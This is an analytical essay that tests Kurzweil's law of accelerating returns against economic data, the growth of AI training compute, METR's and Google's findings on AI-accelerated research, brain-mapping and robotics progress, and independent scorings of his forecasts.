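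Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 per cent a year from the early 1970s to 2014, but by the end it took 18 times as many researchers to sustain that pace as at the start. Research productivity fell by nearly 7 per cent a year. Bloom and colleagues also found declining research productivity in crop yields and medicine, and estimated that it halves about every 13 years for the US economy as a whole.

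Kurzweil's theory always included growing resources, but in his model the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to spending, so 18 times the effort should have produced 18 times the growth rate. In the chip industry, the growth rate stayed about the same. The comparison is imperfect, because Kurzweil's N is spending on computation and Bloom and colleagues counted researchers, but the gap is very large.

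A small change to the model shows what is at stake. Let computing power help research less than proportionally, so that

dV/dt = a × N × V^p

where a is a constant and p measures how strongly existing computing power speeds up further progress. Kurzweil's model has p = 1. Suppose spending grows at a steady rate n, so that N = N₀e^(nt). For p below 1, the solution is

V^(1−p) = V₀^(1−p) + (1 − p) × aN₀ × (e^(nt) − 1) / n

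Eventually the e^(nt) term dominates, and V grows as e^(nt/(1−p)), an ordinary exponential with a constant growth rate of n/(1 − p). The table shows the long-run result if spending grows by 7 per cent a year, roughly the growth rate of research effort on chips.

| p | Long-run growth rate of V | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% a year | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 14% a year | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 35% a year | 2 years |
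| 1 | rises without limit | keeps shrinking |

Moore's law corresponds to a p of about 0.8. This is a strong feedback effect, turning 7 per cent growth in effort into 35 per cent growth in transistors, but a double exponential requires p to be exactly 1. (Above 1, V becomes infinite at a finite date, as in some of Moravec's versions.) If spending stops growing while p is below 1, exponential growth stops too. At p = 0.8, V would eventually increase with the fifth power of time, and its percentage growth rate would fall towards zero.

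Doubling times can nevertheless shrink for a long while when p is below 1. If g is the growth rate of V, the same equation gives

dg/dt = g × (n − (1 − p) × g)

so whenever g is below its long-run value, it rises towards that value and levels off. A technology that starts slowly, or one whose funding suddenly grows faster, will go through a period of real acceleration. The upward bend in Kurzweil's chart is therefore what either model would produce, and only the years after 2000 could tell them apart. Those years look more like p below 1.

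### The economic forecasts

Kurzweil also applied the law to the economy, in a section whose heading called the growth of the 1990s "Not a Bubble". He expected the underlying growth rate to double about every ten years. Growth would then have risen from 3.5 per cent, which he gave as the Federal Reserve's speed limit for growth, to 7 per cent in 2010 and 14 per cent in 2020, making the US economy roughly eight times as large in 2024 as in 2000. According to US Bureau of Economic Analysis figures, it grew to about 1.65 times its 2000 size, an average of 2.1 per cent a year. Growth peaked at about 6 per cent in 2021, during the rebound from the pandemic. Kurzweil also expected recessions to be shallow and short, but the one that began in December 2007 lasted 18 months, longer than any other since the Second World War.

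Productivity growth did not keep accelerating either. Kurzweil cited growth in US output per worker of 1.6 per cent a year until 1994 and 2.4 per cent after that, and believed productivity had reached the steep part of the curve. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which measures output per hour, puts growth at about 2.7 per cent a year from 2000 to 2007 and 1.5 per cent from 2007 to 2019.

Kurzweil anticipated this objection and argued that official statistics understate improvements in quality. He cited the economists Mark Bils and Peter Klenow, who estimated that existing goods were getting better by 1.5 per cent a year, while the official inflation figures allowed for only 0.5 per cent. He may well have been right, but an extra percentage point brings average growth to only about 3 per cent, far below 14. For the forecast to hold, the unmeasured part of the economy would have to have grown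 to several times the size of the measured part.

The essay opens by offering its readers $40 trillion. Kurzweil reasoned that investors were valuing companies as if growth were linear, and that share prices would triple once investors understood that it was exponential. With about $20 trillion in the stock markets, that would add $40 trillion. He expected investors to accept this view gradually "over the next several years". The S&P 500 index of large US companies stood at about 1,370 at the end of January 2001. It fell below 800 in October 2002 and below 700 in March 2009, and did not triple until April 2021. Adjusted for inflation and excluding dividends, it still had not tripled by the end of 2025.

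Kurzweil was further off on life expectancy. He wrote that it was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year per year within ten years. The first figure was too high for the United States, where life expectancy had risen by about 1.4 years over the whole of the 1990s. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, US life expectancy rose from 76.8 years in 2000 to 78.7 in 2010, fell to 76.4 in 2021 during the pandemic, and recovered to 79.0 in 2024. The United Nations estimates that global life expectancy rose from about 66 to 73 years between 2000 and 2024, or 0.3 years per year.

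### Why cheap computing did not speed up the economy

Computing became much cheaper in these decades, so something must have kept the gains from spreading. The economist William Nordhaus examined this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015. In his model, growth takes off only if information can easily substitute for other things. On the demand side, consumers would have to shift their spending towards goods whose prices are falling fast. On the supply side, firms would have to replace labour with computers and software so readily that capital came to earn nearly all income.

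Each route should leave traces in economic statistics well before any takeoff, and Nordhaus looked for them. He found that productivity growth was not speeding up, as it should be if a takeoff were approaching. Capital's share of income was rising as expected, but so slowly that a takeoff would still be many decades away. He concluded that the singularity was not near. These tests can detect an approaching takeoff only if it builds up gradually, so they provide little evidence about a technology that could replace most labour within a few years.

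In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) reprinted his 2005 review of Kurzweil because he found it already contained the analysis he needed for current debates about AI and growth. His argument is about the elasticity of demand for computing, meaning the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is above one, total spending on computing rises as the price falls, and computing takes up a growing share of the economy. If it is below one, total spending falls, and computing becomes a nearly free service in an economy that otherwise carries on as before.

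If the price of computing halves ten times, an elasticity of 1.2 multiplies total spending on it by four, and an elasticity of 0.8 divides it by four. Only a value very close to one gives the steady growth of recent decades, which economists call a knife-edge. John Q suggested one reason why the value might stay there. In problems like weather forecasting, each equal improvement in the result multiplies the computing required, so exponential progress in hardware produces only linear progress in forecasts. He did not rule out that growth could instead speed up. When communications went digital around 1990, he wrote, the rate of technical progress in that sector jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to 70 per cent, and a few years of that across the whole economy would make most economic forecasts irrelevant.

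AI has made the question urgent for investors. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), Quiggin wrote that AI computation is becoming far cheaper and demand for it is growing fast, but perhaps not fast enough to repay the companies building data centres. He thought it slightly more plausible that AI would transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected, but said nobody could be sure. If he is right, Kurzweil's economic forecasts would fail even if his law held perfectly for computing.

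### Is AI speeding up AI research?

All of this evidence is indirect. Kurzweil's central claim is that technology speeds up its own development, and in 2026 researchers could examine that directly inside companies that use AI to build better AI.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week review of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's staff reviewed internal data on model performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Using Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, they estimated that the company's models had improved about twice as fast on well-specified tasks since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

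METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration. This matters for Kurzweil's argument because it separates the effect of better tools from that of more spending. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

The estimated speed-up has a large uncertainty. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Benchmarks also favour tasks with clear answers. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

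Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds again depends on p. One doubling of speed is compatible with p below 1, because growth can accelerate for years as it approaches a constant rate. A series of such doublings would support Kurzweil, if each new generation of AI sped up research by at least as much as the last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR has seen no strong diminishing returns so far, which mildly supports Kurzweil's view, though the evidence covers about a year at one company.

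Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, came to a different conclusion about its own work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the research with humans still involved.

A laboratory can automate much of its work without going much faster overall. If coding takes half the time in a project and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project runs only 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. The two findings are also hard to compare, because an outside group assessed Anthropic, while Google assessed itself. Neither result can be taken as typical of the industry.

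## How did the AI forecasts fare once deep learning arrived?

The companies now using AI to speed up AI research built it in a way that Kurzweil mentioned but did not favour. His essay makes four dated forecasts about machine intelligence:

- In the 2010s, computers would read and understand text on their own.
- In the 2020s, scientists would be able to map every relevant neuron and connection in the human brain.
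- By 2030, robots the size of blood cells, called nanobots, would be scanning brains from inside.
- Before 2030, nonbiological thinking would overtake that of all human brains combined.

Kurzweil's standard for human-level ability included "musical and artistic aptitude, creativity, physically moving through the world" and responding appropriately to emotion. A machine that could only write code or pass exams would not meet that standard.

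### Two routes to intelligent software

In one paragraph of the essay, Kurzweil suggested training large neural networks, combined with other methods, to understand language. He wrote that computers could then read all the world's books and journals, and later gather knowledge from the web.

Kurzweil gave far more space to copying the brain's design, which he called the "most compelling scenario". Scientists would first scan a frozen brain slice by slice, and later use nanobots to scan living ones. Engineers would work out each brain region's method and rebuild it in faster hardware. His best example was Lloyd Watts's software model of part of the human auditory system, which could locate and identify sounds.

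Deep learning, the method behind today's AI, mostly followed the first route. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and "deep" means that there are many layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and passes on an output. Training gradually changes the weights to reduce the network's errors. The method took off in 2012, when AlexNet, a network from the University of Toronto, won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

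Large language models apply this method to text. They predict each word in a vast body of text from the words before it, and adjust their weights to make the right word more likely (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025, *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*).

Kurzweil expected computers to learn to understand text first and then read the world's literature, but they learned by reading it. He also had hopes for networks with highly detailed models of neurons, whereas the units in deep learning are very simple. He was right, though, that machines would share skills easily, since any number of computers can run copies of a trained model.

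Kurzweil's predicted date for computers being able to read was close. In October 2018 Google's BERT model outscored people on a popular test that asks questions about Wikipedia passages, although small changes to the text could easily make models of that generation answer wrongly. Models that could discuss almost any document arrived between 2020 and 2023.

### Brain maps and nanobots

Brain mapping is much further behind. In October 2024 researchers published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. In April 2025 another group published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. By late 2026 nobody had mapped any mammal's whole brain in this much detail in a published study. A human brain has more than a million times the volume of the mouse sample. To map one by the end of 2029, scientists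 would have to increase the volume they can map about 33-fold every year from 2025.

Nanobots that can scan a brain do not exist either. In December 2025 engineers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan described programmable swimming robots measuring about 0.2 by 0.3 millimetres. A brain capillary is less than 0.01 millimetres wide, so the robots would have to be at least 20 times narrower to fit. At the rate of miniaturisation in Kurzweil's essay, a factor of 5.6 per decade, that would take until the mid-2040s. The robots would still need sensors, power and radios.

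These delays did little to slow AI, because its developers were training networks on text instead.

### Growth in training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An earlier study cited by Douglas and Verstyuk found that the training compute of milestone AI systems doubled every 18 months from 1952 to 2010 and every six months from 2010 to 2022. This speedup resembles the shrinking doubling time Kurzweil predicted, but cheaper hardware explains only a small part of it.

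Epoch AI estimates that AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 operations to train in 2012 and that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 in 2025, a billionfold increase. If price-performance doubles every two years, cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 90 over those 13 years, and other causes account for the remaining factor of about 11 million.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, to show where such growth comes from.

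| | AlexNet (2012) | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2 | about 16,000 | 8,000-fold |
| Training time | 5 to 6 days | about 78 days | 14-fold |
| Operations per second achieved by each chip | 5 × 10^11 | 3.4 × 10^14 | 700-fold |
| Training compute | 4.7 × 10^17 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 80 million-fold |

AlexNet's two chips were gaming cards that cost about $500 each. Meta used Nvidia H100s, which sold for around $30,000. Speed per dollar therefore rose only about 12-fold, while the cost of the chips rose about 500,000-fold, from $1,000 to roughly $500 million. Longer training supplied the remaining factor of 14. (The comparison makes hardware progress look slower than it was, because data-centre chips cost more per operation than gaming cards.)

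Kurzweil's model includes spending, and he was right that people would invest more as computing became more useful. But his milestones all concern how much computing $1,000 or one cent will buy. AlexNet ran on $1,000 worth of chips, so it would have fitted on his chart. Its successors ran on more expensive hardware and would not have fitted. That growth in spending was the main reason they improved so fast, and a chart with a fixed budget leaves it out.

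AI also took a growing share of the world's computing. Douglas and Verstyuk note that Nvidia's revenue equalled 3 per cent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18 per cent in 2022. Spending cannot keep growing at this pace, because another 500,000-fold increase would raise the cost of the chips for one model to about $250 trillion, around twice the world's annual economic output.

### Better algorithms

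Algorithms also improved, so developers now get more out of each operation. Researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT traced most of the gain to the transformer, a network design from 2017 whose advantage over older designs grows with compute. The better algorithms would therefore have helped much less without the growth in spending.

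Douglas and Verstyuk also tested how much computing contributes to AI research as a whole. In their model, output depends on computing raised to the power 0.2 and on the number of researchers raised to the power 0.8. They took these exponents from how research organisations divide their income between equipment and staff. Doubling computing power raises output by only about 15 per cent, far less than in Kurzweil's model, where knowledge grows in proportion to computing. The result fits long-run data on papers and patents reasonably well. AI benchmarks improved faster, partly because of AI's growing share of computing.

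### Will machines out-compute humanity before 2030?

Kurzweil estimated that all human brains together perform 10^26 calculations per second. Early in 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. Each H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second at its peak, so the total was about 3 × 10^22, or roughly 1/3,300 of Kurzweil's figure. Phones and personal computers would add to this, but far too little to reach 10^26.

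The total would have to grow more than sevenfold every year to overtake humanity by the end of 2029. Epoch AI estimated recent growth at about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, machines would be short by a factor of almost 30.

The forecast does much better with the brain estimate in Kurzweil's 2024 book, 10^14 calculations per second. Eight billion such brains perform 8 × 10^23 calculations per second, which AI chips would overtake in about 2028. Kurzweil's earlier milestone, the computing power of one brain for $1,000, is still missed under the lower estimate, because that estimate also moves the milestone's date forward. The deadline for overtaking all human brains is fixed, so whether that forecast is met depends almost entirely on which estimate is right.

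### AI in late 2026 on the essay's standard

Mathematics is the clearest success. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these seven famous problems carries a $1 million prize. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026.

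AI can also hold a convincing conversation. In a 2025 Turing test run by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, people chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI at the same time, then decided which was which. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had instructions to play a particular character, they picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the real person. Without those instructions, the figure was 36 per cent. The test was an easy one, since it involved only five minutes of small talk.

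The evidence on emotion and music is thinner. In 2025, Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six language models five tests of emotional intelligence. The models averaged 81 per cent, against 56 per cent for people, but choosing the best answer on a test is easier than comforting someone. In a survey for the streaming service Deezer the same year, 97 per cent of listeners failed to sort three tracks correctly into human and AI-made. Random guessing would fail about 88 per cent of the time, so the listeners evidently could not hear the difference. The result is weak evidence about whether AI can invent a new style.

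Moving through the physical world is the weakest area. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised each task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes, keeping only its own notes and code from practice. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

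Real robots are harder to control. The robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra operate a two-armed robot in 16 tasks, 30 times each. The model's average success rate was 41.2 per cent, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). Its predecessor had averaged 19.6 per cent two months earlier. The new model also unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

Robot control is improving very fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracked five robot-control benchmarks and found that the share of tasks the best system completed at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 25 to 43 per cent in three months, after rising from 17 to 25 per cent over the whole previous year. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, also found that robots are still slow and that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved. *Robot-Use Agents* points out that language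 models pause to think between commands and may be less reliable than established robotic systems, which matters most where safety is at stake.

AI has not reached human level by the essay's standard. It is better than most people at mathematics, but it fails more than half of a set of simple manual tasks, so it does not move through the world as people do.

### The 2029 date and the Kapor bet

Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, reports that Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that AI would reach human level by 2029, and that he tied the date to machines capable of a trillion operations per second. That threshold is hard to reconcile with the essay, which estimates the brain's capacity at 20,000 times that rate.

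Kurzweil still expected the milestone around 2029 and a merger of human and machine intelligence by 2045, according to ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (September 2026). In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he gave no dates but argued that AI already extends human thinking because people created it.

Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor has much stricter rules than the San Diego experiment. Three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must rank it at least as human as two of the three people. Today's AI may be good enough to win, but a five-minute test can't show whether it is.

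Most forecasters expect human-level AI later than Kurzweil does, though they define it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, in April and May. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Respondents forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed.

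The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Without that assumption the dates are later, and a rough combination of the experts' figures gives even odds only in the late 2050s.

This definition is narrower than the essay's, because it leaves out physical work, but far more demanding than a Turing test. A machine could win Kurzweil his bet in 2029 and still be unable to do most office jobs. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, forecasts a different milestone, the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's timelines had shortened slightly.

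There are signs that the panel underestimates AI. The Millennium Prize result came 14 years before the deadline in the survey question about it. The panel also predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would take. The median answers were between 3 and 4 hours, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Both cases give reason to expect the panel's dates to move closer, though neither proves that 2050 is too late.

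### Scoring the predictions

Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, made many specific predictions for 2009 and 2019. They overlap with the essay's predictions, which include glasses that would write images directly onto the retina by 2010 and make computers disappear as separate objects. Kurzweil has rated 127 of 147 predictions from his books (86 per cent) as correct or essentially correct.

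Outside assessors were much less generous than Kurzweil. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong divided the book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. They rated 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. The figures from a second group, recruited through another website, were 30 and 57 per cent. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own record.

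Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. In 2020 Armstrong had 34 people grade 105 statements. Only 24 per cent of their ratings were "true" or "weakly true", and half were outright "false". Only five statements got the same rating from everyone who graded them, and all five were rated "false". The predictions about virtual reality did especially badly.

Dan Luu, a programmer who reviewed the records of well-known futurists in 2022, rated Kurzweil's predictions 7 per cent accurate. He used a list of predictions from Wikipedia that a supporter had cited for the 86 per cent figure. Luu counted near misses as wrong, whereas Kurzweil counted predictions that were a year or two off as essentially correct.

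Different grading rules give different scores from the same data. Armstrong's 24 per cent for 2019 is based on all the individual ratings pooled together, and it falls to 12 per cent if only "true" ratings count. Luu instead averaged the ratings for each statement, and only 3 of the 105 came out as true. But averaging pulls scores towards the middle when assessors disagree, so it also cuts the share of plainly false predictions from 50 to about 30 per cent. The 3 per cent figure is therefore misleadingly low, and no more reliable than the 86 per cent figure, which is too high.

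The score also depends on how a grader divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel but added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted these as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. There is also no good baseline for comparison, because some of the statements were obvious in 1999 and others were far-fetched.

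None of these reviews scored software and hardware separately. In a comment on Armstrong's results, one reader argued that Kurzweil had overestimated progress in hardware and biology but done much better on software. Carbon-nanotube chips were not close to replacing silicon by 2019, but speech recognition and translation apps had arrived and neural networks were widely used, though some of these predictions came true only just in time. The essay's own forecasts fit this pattern. Computers learned to read within a few years of the date he gave, while complete maps of the human brain and nanobots that could scan one are still far off.
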